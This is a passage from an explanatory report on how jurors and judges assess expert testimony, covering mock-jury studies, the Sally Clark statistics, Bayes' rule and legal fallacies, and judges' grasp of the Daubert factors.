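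Jurors are presumably motivated to weigh an expert's reasoning, since someone's money or freedom depends on their verdict, but they may not be able to follow it. The theory therefore predicts that they will rely on the reasoning when they can follow it and on the expert's credentials when they cannot.

### Credentials and difficult testimony

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested this prediction with a one-hour video of a fictional lawsuit much like Joiner's. A worker blamed PCBs for his cancer, and the only dispute was whether they had caused it. In the four versions of the trial, the plaintiff's expert, a biochemistry professor, had either highly prestigious or more modest credentials and testified in either plain or technical language. The defense expert always had impressive credentials and used technical language.

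In the plain version, the plaintiff's expert said that PCBs had caused liver disease and liver cancer in rats and mice. In the technical version, he talked about "tumor induction" and "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions contained the same information. When Cooper and colleagues tried both versions on 20 people, the technical one seemed harder to understand but about as persuasive.

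The results fit the theory. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive to mock jurors when his testimony was technical, but had little effect when it was plain.

The experiment had only 54 participants, with 12 to 16 watching each version, so a few people with strong opinions could have changed the result. It also included no cross-examination or deliberation. More importantly, it could not show that relying on credentials led anyone to the wrong verdict, because the fictional case had no right answer. The defense expert always had impressive credentials. If experts with better credentials are right more often, a juror who could not follow the testimony had a good reason to prefer the defense expert to a plaintiff's expert with modest credentials.

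More recent experiments have found weaker effects of credentials. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) report three mock-jury studies with 1,853 participants, in which an expert testified about DNA evidence. The expert's level of education (doctorate or bachelor's degree) made no consistent difference to verdicts, and neither did whether the expert had handled the evidence personally. Jurors' satisfaction with the explanation consistently mattered. Jurors who found it satisfying thought the expert knew more, and were then more likely to give the verdict that the testimony supported.

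This could mean that jurors attend to content. But Gittings and colleagues suggest that confidence, clarity and fluency may make an explanation satisfying, and an expert who is wrong can have all three. Jurors may also notice real knowledge without acting on it. In *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* (2015), 136 students watched a five-minute video of an expert testifying that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. Students who saw a more knowledgeable version of the expert noticed the knowledge, but they agreed with the expert no more often and liked the expert less.

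### Which flaws jurors notice

To measure discrimination, researchers have to vary the quality of the science. McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez did this in 2009 with a fictional sexual harassment lawsuit. The plaintiff's expert described a study of whether sexualized advertisements change how men behave toward women. In the sound version, some men saw sexualized advertisements and others saw ordinary ones. A woman who did not know which kind each man had seen then interviewed him. Other mock jurors heard about a version with one of three flaws:

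- Every man saw the sexualized advertisements, so there was no control group to show how the men would have behaved otherwise.
- One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualized advertisements and another interviewed the rest, so the interviewer might explain any difference. Researchers call this a confound.
- The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, so her expectations could have affected the interview. This is experimenter bias.

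Mock jurors rated a study lower when it lacked a control group, but not significantly lower when it had a confound or experimenter bias. None of these flaws affected their verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found the same pattern with 223 Californians who read about a child sexual abuse trial. A defense expert described a study of how misleading questions affect children's memories, and participants gave significantly lower ratings only to the version without a control group.

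Most participants apparently knew the facts behind the other flaws but did not see why they mattered, the same difficulty that the infant mice in *Joiner* would have posed for a jury. When the researchers asked what had happened in the study, 86% of those who read the confounded version correctly picked out the detail that made it flawed, as did 90% of those who read the version with experimenter bias. The experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on the ratings, but it could have missed a small one.

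Mock jurors can overlook even a missing control group. In an earlier experiment, only those who enjoyed effortful thinking responded to the omission. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) cites a national survey in which 60% of American adults recognized the value of a control group, so a typical jury of twelve would include several people who do not.

Sample size is easier for laypeople to appreciate. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) had people read short criminal cases in which a defense lawyer cited a study of false memories with either about 10 or about 1,000 participants. The table shows how much confidence people had in the study's findings, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each row represents about 90 people.

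| Who rated the study | About 10 participants | About 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, first experiment | 53 | 68 |
| Laypeople, second experiment | 54 | 65 |
| People with doctorates, first experiment | 43 | 70 |
| People with doctorates, second experiment | 50 | 73 |

People with doctorates, but not laypeople, also had slightly more confidence in replications, which repeat an earlier study, and in meta-analyses, which combine many studies. Neither group had significantly more confidence in a study whose authors had registered their plans in advance.

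A real juror might find sample size harder to judge. Each participant read about both large and small studies, which made the contrast obvious, but a juror may hear about only one study.

None of these features changed how guilty people thought the defendant was, but this was not necessarily a mistake. Even a large study showing that suggestive questions distort memory does not show that they misled a particular witness. Every version included research that favored the defendant, so the experiment cannot show whether the research affected judgments of guilt.

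### Opposing experts, cross-examination and instructions

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination, opposing experts and jury instructions to limit the harm if a judge admitted bad science. These safeguards could help jurors tell sound science from flawed science, or just make them trust all experts less. An experiment can distinguish these effects only if it tests the safeguards on both sound and flawed science.

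In a 2008 study by Levett and Kovera, community members read a transcript of a child sexual abuse trial in which a defense expert described either a sound study or one without a control group. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version explained what was wrong with the study's methods. Mock jurors convicted more often when there was an opposing expert, whether the defense expert's study was sound or flawed and whether or not the opposing expert discussed its methods. Hans notes that the jurors recognized some difference in quality between the studies. But the opposing expert mostly made them more skeptical, even of good evidence.

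The psychologist Margaret Kovera, reviewing this research in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, explains that an opposing expert made jurors doubt that other scientists accepted the research, which led them to doubt both experts. The exception was a 2015 experiment in which the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to show jurors the study's flaws and how they undermined its conclusions. This helped jurors tell sound research from flawed research, so part of the problem may be that spoken criticism of a study's methods is hard to follow.

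Opposing experts have had clearer effects when the evidence is forensic. Hans describes an experiment by Mitchell and Garrett (2021) in which a defense expert neutralized the prosecution's fingerprint evidence, either by saying the print's quality was too poor to judge or by saying it ruled out the defendant. An expert who discussed methods and error rates was less effective. But in a 2024 experiment by Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich, testimony about research on the limits of firearms examination weakened the prosecution's evidence.

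These results show that jurors are influenced by a defense expert, but not that they can tell when the expert is right. Canceling the effect of the fingerprint evidence serves justice only if that evidence was unreliable. A defense expert who wrongly called a clear print unusable might be just as persuasive.

According to Kovera's review, scientifically informed questions during cross-examination helped mock jurors recognize the problem with a missing control group, the flaw they were already most likely to notice. The questions did not help jurors recognize that a study failed to measure what it was supposed to measure, or that a psychological test gave unreliable results.

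The success of cross-examination also depends on lawyers finding the flaws. When Kovera and two colleagues showed lawyers the harassment case, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and the quality of the study made no difference. In their plans for cross-examination, the lawyers seldom mentioned flaws in the study's design, and they criticized the design of the sound study as often as that of the flawed ones.

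Judges' instructions seem to help least. In one mock sexual assault trial, 155 participants heard invalid testimony about hair comparison. They gave more not-guilty verdicts when a defense expert explained the testimony's limits. Instructions from the judge had no effect on verdicts, so the instructions neither helped participants tell good testimony from bad nor made them less trusting. Jurors also have trouble with instructions in general. Cooper and colleagues cite research from 1977 in which some jurors misunderstood more than half of what the judge told them about the law.

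### Experience and certainty in forensic testimony

The US National Institute of Justice funded some of the most realistic mock-jury experiments on forensic experts' testimony. *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016) reports on three of them, with 904 participants online and 876 in person. The in-person jurors watched a 35- to 40-minute trial video and then deliberated in groups of six to eight. The main evidence was a bite mark in a rape case or a fingerprint in an attempted murder case. Many jurors in the first experiment were people a Phoenix court had excused from jury service that day.

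In the first experiment, the examiner's experience had the largest effect on how credible the forensic evidence seemed. Whether scientists had validated the technique had no overall effect in that experiment or in a third. This was a poor way to tell strong evidence from weak, because validation is direct evidence that a technique works, while Schweitzer knows of no evidence that experienced forensic examiners are more accurate than inexperienced ones. However, experience did not directly affect verdicts.

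The second experiment varied the examiner's certainty. Jurors' individual verdicts were over three times as likely to be guilty when the examiner said the defendant was definitely the source of the mark as when the examiner called the mark "consistent" with the defendant. Other forensic evidence that favored the defendant had little influence before deliberation, but afterward it mattered nearly as much as the examiner's certainty, presumably because some jurors had pointed it out to the others.

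The third experiment tested whether jurors would be more cautious if the examiner admitted that such identifications can be wrong. The admission reduced their confidence in bite marks but slightly increased their confidence in fingerprints. Jurors may have already had more faith in fingerprints, so the admission made the examiner seem honest rather than unreliable. A warning about error can therefore increase people's confidence in a method they already trust, and the warning alone doesn't give them the method's error rate.

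### Deliberating over two experts

Schweitzer's second experiment suggests that jurors can correct each other's oversights, but its fictional trial had no right answer. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) designed a trial in which they could score verdicts for accuracy. They divided 192 students into 32 juries of six, and each jury heard a recording of a trial about PCBs and colon cancer. One expert's rat study had a control group, a realistic way of giving the rats PCBs, and peer review. The other expert's study lacked all three and reached the opposite conclusion. The two experts had similar credentials, and the researchers varied which side had the better study. They counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the expert who had the better study.

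For every jury, the lawyers attacked both experts over their credentials, fees and how often they testified for the same side. For half of the juries, a lawyer also pointed out the flaws in the weaker study. The student jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after deliberating.

| What the cross-examination covered | Stronger expert, before | Stronger expert, after | Weaker expert, before | Weaker expert, after |
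|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, fees and past testimony | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| The same, plus the weaker study's flaws | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the two experts almost equally before deliberating. Afterward, they trusted the weaker expert much less and the stronger expert more. Jurors who had heard only about credentials, fees and past testimony ended up with a much smaller gap in trust between the two.

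It is less clear how much the verdicts improved. Salerno and colleagues conclude that deliberation made jurors more accurate when they had heard about the flaws. When they had not, those who disliked effortful thinking seemed to become less accurate, though this change was not quite statistically significant. But the simple averages rose by about the same amount in both conditions.

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the right verdict. About a fifth failed to agree within half an hour, so about 13 must have agreed on the wrong one. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual verdicts after deliberation, which averaged about 17 on a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one). Neither figure is a safe basis for strong conclusions.

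Of the 1,642 comments the juries made about the experts, 80% were about the content of the testimony and 14% were about matters such as credentials and fees. Juries that made a larger share of comments about credentials, fees and similar matters were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. Salerno and colleagues suggest that jurors who already favored the stronger expert used these points to persuade others who did not understand the science or were not convinced by it. The overall link was only just statistically significant, so it needs confirmation. If the link is real, discussing matters such as credentials and fees can help a group reach the right answer even when they don't indicate which expert is right.

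### What real jurors do

Hans, a legal scholar who has studied juries for decades, thinks real juries are more competent than many critics assume. For *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, Ivković and Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials and developed a model of how jurors judge both the expert and the testimony. Jurors in interviews can report what they think they paid attention to, but people often misremember or misunderstand their own reasons.

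Recordings of real juries provide better evidence. Shari Diamond, Neil Vidmar and colleagues obtained rare permission to study the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may submit questions to witnesses. Hans reports that these jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which only 5.8% were about credentials or experience. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. During deliberations, the jurors who seemed to understand the evidence best helped the rest and tended to have the most influence.

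This is strong evidence against the idea that jurors ignore the science and look only at the expert's résumé, but weaker evidence that they judge the science correctly. Most of McAuliff and Duckworth's participants also took in what the expert said, but didn't recognize that a confound made the study less reliable. Jurors can ask sensible questions about causation without being able to judge the answers.

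The legal scholar Richard Lempert looked instead at the outcomes of 13 complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied in depth. He considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. Where juries went wrong, he mostly blamed the lawyers or the court. In one asbestos case, for example, the plaintiffs' expert said that their lung disease would get worse over time. The defense called nobody to explain that the disease's course varies, so the jury assumed that every plaintiff would become as ill as the sickest one. The jurors could hardly have known this themselves, which shows how much they depend on someone else to expose an expert's mistake.

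Hans also points out that judges usually agree with their juries. In a 1966 study, judges said they would have reached the same verdict in 78% of trials, and they disagreed no more often when the evidence was difficult. Hans argues that if juries didn't understand difficult evidence, disagreement should rise in those cases. This reasoning holds only if judges understand the evidence better than jurors do.

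### Short trials and volunteer jurors

Researchers can use staged trials to test whether jurors notice a planted flaw, but not to measure how often real juries reach the wrong verdict. Real trials differ in ways that could make jurors better or worse at judging experts.

Some differences make the mock juror's job easier. McAuliff and Duckworth's participants could reread any part of a 16-page summary, while a real juror usually hears testimony once. A flaw is also easier to spot in a few pages than in several weeks of evidence. According to research that Cooper and colleagues cite, jurors in long trials are less likely than those in short ones to have a college education or relevant knowledge. This is partly because courts excuse professionals and lawyers remove people who know the subject.

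Other differences make the task harder for mock jurors than for real ones. Many mock jurors have no chance to deliberate, ask questions or hear a thorough cross-examination, and Salerno and colleagues' results suggest that discussion can help when someone has already pointed out the flaws. Mock jurors also have less reason to concentrate. The students in Salerno and colleagues' experiment were 19 years old on average and took part for course credit. Schweitzer's in-person trials were more realistic, but most of the juries reached a verdict within 20 minutes, and their verdicts could not send anyone to prison.

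## Experiments and cases on statistical testimony

Experts sometimes testify in numbers, such as the chance that a stranger's DNA would match a sample from a crime scene. A juror can remember a correct number and still misunderstand what it implies about guilt. Her conclusion is easier to check than one about a disputed rat study, because the laws of probability determine how much the number should change her mind.

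### The Sally Clark case

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, Christopher in 1996 at 11 weeks old and Harry in 1998 at 8 weeks. In 1999 a jury voted ten to two to convict her of murdering both. According to the Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003), the medical experts at her trial disagreed widely about how the boys had died. Roy Meadow, a pediatrician testifying for the prosecution, told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. Cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), is a baby's sudden death that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation.

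Meadow's figure came from a government-funded study, which estimated that SIDS killed 1 in 8,543 babies in families with no smoker, at least one wage earner and a mother over 26. Multiplying 8,543 by itself gives about 73 million. Meadow said that two such deaths would happen by chance about once a century, and compared them to backing an 80-to-1 winner in the Grand National, a horse race, four years running.

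Multiplying the two chances is correct only if the deaths are independent, meaning a first SIDS death doesn't change the risk of a second. But brothers share genes and a home. The statistician Dawid explained in his statement for the appeal, *Sally Clark Appeal*, that if some unmeasured factor makes SIDS more likely, a first death suggests the factor is present, which raises the risk for the next child. Meadow's calculation resembles counting two experts as independent when both relied on the same study.

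Other estimates of the chance of two SIDS deaths vary enormously:

| Source | Families | Risk of a second SIDS death | Chance of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | Low-risk | Same as the first | 1 in 73 million |
| Sesardic | Low-risk | Four times the first | 1 in 18 million |
| Joyce | All | About 13 times the first | 1 in 130,000 |

The last row comes from Joyce's *Beyond reasonable doubt* (2002), which draws on work by the mathematician Ray Hill. Hill later estimated that the risk was five to ten times greater for a second sibling, a figure cited in Australia's Folbigg Inquiry. Most of the gap between the last two rows comes from the choice of families, because SIDS was more than six times as common in the general population as in low-risk families.

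The philosopher Sesardic (2007) defends Meadow in *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?*. Several leading SIDS researchers believed that a first death did not raise the risk of a second, and bereaved parents may take extra care with their next child. Sesardic argues that the statisticians who criticized Meadow for making statistical claims outside his expertise also went beyond their own by making claims about pediatrics. But Meadow did not tell the jury that his figure depended on a disputed assumption, or that the study's report had warned about other factors that run in families. A defense expert who had helped edit the report did tell the jury that squaring the figure was an oversimplification.

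### Comparing two rare explanations

Even a correct figure would have been the chance that a family like Clark's would lose two babies to SIDS, not the probability that she was innocent. *How general is the natural frequency effect?* recalculates the figure with a second death 4.3 times as likely as the first and still gets only about 1 in 17 million. Jurors could still mistake this corrected number for the probability of innocence.

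Dawid applied Meadow's method to murder to show that every possible explanation for the two babies' deaths was rare. Of 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives a chance of 1 in 2.2 billion that a family would have two babies murdered. If 1 in 73 million ruled out SIDS, this figure would rule out murder even more firmly. Dawid did not endorse it as an estimate, since squaring is no more justified for murder than for SIDS.

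The probability that the deaths were natural depends on how the chance of two SIDS deaths in a family compares with the chance of two murders. Joyce estimated that about 1 family in 100,000 would lose two babies to SIDS and about 1 in 217,000 would have two murdered. These estimates give a probability of just over two thirds that the deaths were natural, before any medical evidence is considered. Joyce guessed the murder figure by taking one tenth of the rate at which mothers kill a single baby. She also rounded the SIDS figure up from 1 in 130,000, which would have given 63%.

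Sesardic thinks that such estimates are too favorable to the defense. If a tenth of the deaths recorded as SIDS are really hidden homicides, a single SIDS death is only 5.6 times as likely as a single infant murder. He also puts the risk of a second SIDS death at no more than about four times the average, or roughly 1 in 350. The chance that a parent who has killed one baby without being caught will kill another may be much higher. Nobody has good data on that chance, but on these figures double murder becomes the more likely explanation if it is above about 1 in 60.

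Counting actual cases avoids the multiplication. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* describes a study by Carpenter and colleagues of families who had another baby after an unexpected infant death. The team identified 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two families with probable double homicides. This suggests odds of about nine to one in favor of SIDS, although Sesardic cites a critic who thought Carpenter's team had counted some suspicious deaths as SIDS. Both the count and the earlier estimates leave out other natural causes, such as infection.

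The Royal Statistical Society (2001) said publicly that the 1 in 73 million figure had "no statistical basis". It said that jurors needed to weigh SIDS against murder and that a figure for only one of them was easy to misinterpret. Clark's first appeal had already failed in 2000. The judges accepted that the figure did not help decide whether the deaths were natural, but they considered the rest of the evidence overwhelming.

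A second appeal succeeded in January 2003, mainly because of evidence that the jury never heard. The pathologist who examined Harry had not disclosed tests that found bacteria in the fluid around his brain and spine, which suggested that he might have died of an infection. When the jurors asked whether there were blood tests for Harry, the pathologist's answers were accurate but did not mention the abnormal results. The Court of Appeal added that the statistics would probably have been a separate reason to quash the convictions if the lawyers had fully argued the point. Nobody can know how the jurors would have voted without the statistics, but the court suspected that they had a major effect, even though the trial judge had warned that courts do not convict people on statistics.

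### Bayes' rule and two fallacies

A juror has to combine a statistic with everything else she knows about the case. Bayes' rule shows how:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. For DNA evidence, experts often give a random match probability, the chance that a randomly chosen person would match the sample. If the person who left the sample is certain to match and the laboratory makes no mistakes, the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the random match probability.

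Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, with a random match probability of 1 in a million. The likelihood ratio is then a million. The table shows the result for three starting points, and how it changes if the laboratory wrongly reports a match for 1 in 1,000 innocent people.

| Odds that he left the sample, before the test | After a match, with a perfect laboratory | After a match, with the 1 in 1,000 error rate |
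|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 million | 1 to 10 (9%) | 1 to 10,000 (0.01%) |
| 1 to 100 | 10,000 to 1 (99.99%) | 10 to 1 (91%) |
| Even | 1 million to 1 (99.9999%) | 1,000 to 1 (99.9%) |

The first row might apply if the police knew only that the source was one of about 10 million men. The last row assumes even odds, which is common in paternity cases. According to *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*, analysts quite often start from even odds and report the resulting probability that a man is the father. That probability depends on an assumption about the other evidence, which DNA analysts are in no special position to judge.

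Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named two errors people make with statistical evidence. One, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to mistake the chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a matching person is innocent. An experienced prosecutor told one of them that if a defendant shares the attacker's blood type, which 10% of people have, there is a 90% chance that the defendant is guilty. By the same reasoning, if every lawyer owns a briefcase and only 10% of people do, anyone with a briefcase is 90% likely to be a lawyer. If the other evidence gave the defendant a 20% chance of being guilty, the blood match would raise it to 71%. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) notes that defense lawyers have used the same faulty reasoning to argue for innocence.

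The defense attorney's fallacy is to treat a match as nearly worthless because many other people would match too. If 1% of people have a blood type, 10,000 people in a city of a million have it. But hardly any of them are suspects, and the match still makes the defendant's guilt much more likely.

Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy may still be right that the defendant is guilty. UnHerd (2024) describes a conviction based on DNA evidence that a court overturned after a statistician pointed out the fallacy. A second jury also found the man guilty.

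### Undervaluing evidence and misreading it

In their first experiment, Thompson and Schumann asked 144 undergraduates to judge a robbery suspect. The students first estimated the probability of his guilt without the forensic evidence, at 25% on average. They then learned that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the robber's mask, and that the hair of 2% of people would be too. An expert described the 2% in one of two ways.

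| The expert's description | Prosecutor's fallacy | Defense attorney's fallacy | Average final estimate of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2% chance of a match if the suspect was innocent | 22% | 8% | 72% |
| 2% of people, or 20,000 in a city of a million | 4% | 17% | 53% |

The researchers counted an answer of exactly 98% as the prosecutor's fallacy, and an answer unchanged from the first estimate as the defense attorney's fallacy. An answer of 98% would be correct for someone whose first estimate was 50%, but many who gave it explained that they had subtracted 2% from 100%. The difference in how often people committed the defense attorney's fallacy could easily be due to chance.

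Some of these students misread the number, and most undervalued it. Applying Bayes' rule to each student's own first estimate would have given an average of 93%, but their final estimates averaged 63%. A student who started at 25% should have ended at 94%, so the fallacious answer of 98% was much closer to the correct figure than the average answer was. The fallacy does far more harm when there is little other evidence. If the chance of guilt was 1 in 1,000 before the match, it should rise to only about 5%.

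In the second experiment, 73 students read about a detective who thought a murder suspect had a 10% chance of being guilty. The detective then learned that the suspect had the killer's blood type, which only 1% of people have. The students also read an argument for each fallacy. Sixty-eight percent called the defense argument correct, 29% called the prosecution argument correct, and 22% recognized that both were wrong. On average, the students put the chance of guilt after the blood evidence at 28%, while Bayes' rule gives 92%.

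Only 4% of students in this experiment gave an answer that fit the prosecutor's fallacy, while 66% gave at least one that fit the defense attorney's fallacy. Similarly, *Probabilistic scientific evidence* reports two studies in which mock jurors underused statistical evidence and made many mistakes about it, but showed no sign of the prosecutor's fallacy. How often people commit each fallacy therefore seems to depend heavily on the case and the wording.

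### Likelihood ratios, words and shoeprints

Some forensic scientists prefer to give likelihood ratios instead of random match probabilities, or to translate them into words. A scale from a British association of forensic providers translates them as follows:

| Likelihood ratio | Support for the explanation |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Weak or limited |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong |
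| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Very strong |
| Over 1 million | Extremely strong |

*Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) compared three ways of expressing the strength of forensic evidence. In the study, 541 American adults read a summary of a sexual assault case in which either DNA or a shoeprint linked the defendant to the victim's bathroom. The expert expressed the strength of the evidence as a random match probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, as the equivalent likelihood ratio, or as "moderate" or "very strong" support.

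Participants rated their own understanding at 6 out of 7 on average, yet 64% accepted at least one misreading of the expert's testimony. One such misreading was that the DNA had only a one-in-a-million chance of coming from anyone else. Thompson and Newman call this the source probability error, which is the prosecutor's fallacy applied to who left the sample instead of who is guilty. People accepted a misreading most often after hearing a likelihood ratio (86%) or a random match probability (78%), and much less often when the expert used words instead of numbers (26%).

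This doesn't show that words are easier to understand, because the false statements contained numbers, and someone who had heard only "very strong support" could reject them because the expert had never mentioned a number. Verdicts also didn't vary with the strength of the shoeprint evidence when the expert used words or likelihood ratios, though they did when the expert gave a random match probability. With DNA evidence, verdicts varied with its strength in every format.

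People who misread the evidence in different ways also reached different verdicts:

| Misreadings accepted | Share who voted guilty |
|---|---|
| Source probability error only | 32% |
| Neither | 15% |
| Both | 5% |
| Defense attorney's fallacy only | 3% |

The misreadings may have affected the verdicts, but people who already thought the defendant was guilty may also have been more willing to accept an incriminating statement.

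Undervaluing is harder to measure, because a juror may reasonably discount an expert's number. To allow for this, Thompson and Newman asked participants how likely it was that coincidence, laboratory error or planted evidence would incriminate an innocent man. They then calculated how much weight the forensic evidence would deserve if those estimates were right. By this standard, participants gave DNA about the right weight but gave shoeprints only about a thirtieth of the weight they deserved. People may find DNA more credible, whatever number the expert gives.

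The way researchers ask the question also affects the answers. These results came from people who ticked a box on a scale running from "impossible" through steps such as "1 chance in 1,000" to "certain". When others had to write down the odds themselves, their typical answer changed by a factor of only 1.5, although their own estimates of error implied a factor of nearly 100. Some apparent undervaluing may therefore be a reluctance to write down very large numbers.

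### Weak evidence and error rates

Evidence that weakly favors the prosecution should slightly raise the probability of guilt. But in 2013, Martire and colleagues found that it sometimes made people think guilt was less likely, and called this the weak evidence effect. Thompson and Newman did not test evidence that the expert called weak, but 10% of their participants lowered their estimate of guilt after hearing moderate evidence, compared with 4% after hearing very strong evidence.

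This is a mistake if only the evidence has changed. In a real trial, though, a juror might suspect that a prosecutor who offers weak evidence has nothing better, which is how Milgrom and Roberts's skeptical listener reasons. That inference can be sound when stronger evidence would probably exist if the defendant were guilty, but not when the crime scene could only have yielded a faint print.

Jurors also have to combine the chance of a coincidental match with the chance of a laboratory error. The larger of the two limits how strong the evidence can be. If a laboratory makes a mistake once in every 1,000 cases, a random match probability of 1 in a trillion is barely stronger evidence than one of 1 in a million. In an earlier study that Thompson and Newman describe, people from a county jury pool generally gave DNA evidence about the right weight, but gave it too much when the chance of a laboratory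 error was high.

In the 2015 experiment, the expert admitted under cross-examination that his number covered only the chance of a coincidental match. Participants still thought a laboratory error was less likely when he reported a rarer match. They may have assumed his figure allowed for every kind of mistake. Telling jurors that errors are possible is therefore unlikely to be enough, as Schweitzer's mock trials also suggest. An expert could instead give one figure for the chance of a false match from any cause, if tests had measured the laboratory's error rate.

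### Natural frequencies

The best-supported remedy is to replace probabilities with natural frequencies, which are counts of cases within one imagined group. In the DNA example, about 10 million men could have left the sample. One of them did, and he matches. About 10 others match by coincidence. If nothing else points to the suspect, he is one of 11 matching men, so the chance that he left the sample is 1 in 11. This is the answer Bayes' rule gives, but a juror can reach it by counting.

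Hoffrage, Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested natural frequencies in *Communicating Statistical Information* (2000), using DNA cases in which laboratories could make mistakes. When the statistics were given as probabilities, 13% of legal professionals and under 1% of law students correctly worked out the chance that the defendant was the source of the DNA. With natural frequencies, 68% of the professionals and 44% of the students got it right, and both groups gave fewer guilty verdicts than they did with probabilities.

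The same method can handle more than one piece of evidence. Dawid used invented figures to show how the court could have reasoned about Clark. Suppose that 4,000 families have each lost two babies, 3,000 of them to SIDS and 1,000 to murder. Suppose also that the medical signs in the case appear in 1 in 100 of the SIDS families and 1 in 20 of the murder families. Then 30 SIDS families and 50 murder families have the signs. The medical evidence therefore raises the probability of murder from 25% to 62.5% (50 out of 80), which still leaves a great deal of doubt.

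More than half of the law students still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies. Frequencies can also lead people to undervalue evidence. When the expert in Thompson and Schumann's experiment mentioned 20,000 matching people, fewer students committed the prosecutor's fallacy, but their average estimate of guilt fell further below the correct one. Other experiments that Thompson and Newman cite found that people give a DNA match less weight when the wording makes it easier to imagine someone else matching. Each side's lawyers can therefore choose the wording that suits them. Frequencies also mislead when the figures behind them are wrong, and "one family in 73 million" would have misled Clark's jury just as badly.

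### Bayes' rule in English courts

English courts have resisted teaching jurors Bayes' rule. In *R v Adams* (1996), DNA evidence linked Denis Adams to a rape, but the victim had not identified him and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A statistician for the defense explained to the jury how to use Bayes' rule to combine this evidence. The jury convicted Adams, but the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial because the judge had not properly told jurors how to weigh the evidence if they preferred not to use the formula. The court also strongly criticized the method, which it thought would distract jurors with needless complexity. At the retrial, jurors received a questionnaire to help them apply Bayes' rule, and they convicted Adams again. A second appeal failed, and the court again discouraged the approach. *Bayes in the dock (again)*, a post on a scientist's blog (telescoper, 2013), discusses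 a report that the court had rejected Bayesian reasoning in another case.

The court had a point about the inputs. Nobody has measured how often guilty men have alibis from their girlfriends compared with innocent men, so each juror would have to invent a number, and their numbers might differ. But jurors who avoid the formula still have to weigh the DNA match against the alibi, and with no method for doing so, they can easily commit one of the two fallacies without noticing.

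The court was more willing to accept natural frequencies. In *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), which involved a different Adams, it explained the prosecutor's fallacy and set out how experts should present DNA evidence. It suggested telling jurors roughly how many people in the country would match and that the defendant is one of them, then letting them decide from the other evidence whether he was the source. But this guidance was about DNA, and three years later the defense did not object when Meadow gave Clark's jury the figure of 1 in 73 million.

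## Surveys, experiments and court records on judges as gatekeepers

In an American court, Clark's lawyers could have asked the judge to exclude Meadow's figure, and under *Daubert* the judge would have had to decide whether it was reliable. Few judges have scientific training, so they often face the same difficulty as jurors. Researchers have studied how judges handle this difficulty by questioning them about science, giving them fictional cases with planted flaws and analyzing their rulings.

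### What judges understand about science

Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues (2001), in *Asking the gatekeepers*, questioned a representative sample of 400 state court judges about the *Daubert* factors. The judges overwhelmingly supported gatekeeping, whichever standard their state followed. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, which the Supreme Court had used to explain testability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate.

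A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show that it is wrong. "This fluid causes tumors in rats" is falsifiable because researchers can expose rats to the fluid and count the tumors. But no observation could disprove "This fluid causes cancer in susceptible people" if the only sign of being susceptible is getting cancer. An error rate is how often a method gives wrong answers. A firearms examiner can err by matching a bullet to the wrong gun or by failing to match it to the right one. To know how strongly a match incriminates a defendant, a judge needs the rate of false matches, not the overall error rate.

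Judges gave more weight to general acceptance, which a novice can check without understanding the method. Jurs (2015) found the same preference in *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox*, a survey of trial judges in six states. Asked which factors helped them rule on an expert's reliability, 96% of the judges chose general acceptance, the highest share for any factor, and 70% chose error rate, the lowest. Only 55% were entirely or mostly comfortable with these rulings, compared with 85% for requests to decide a case without a trial. Only 158 of the 996 judges contacted completed the survey, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

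A judge who cannot explain falsifiability to an interviewer might still recognize an untestable theory after reading a good brief from the opposing lawyer. The interviews therefore measure what judges know before a case, but not how well they rule after both sides have argued it.

Judges also seem to know which forensic methods are weak. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of 164 judges from 39 states who had attended programs at the National Judicial College. The judges considered DNA evidence the most reliable and bite marks and shoeprints the least. They underestimated the error rates of most methods, but by much less than laypeople, lawyers and even some forensic practitioners did.

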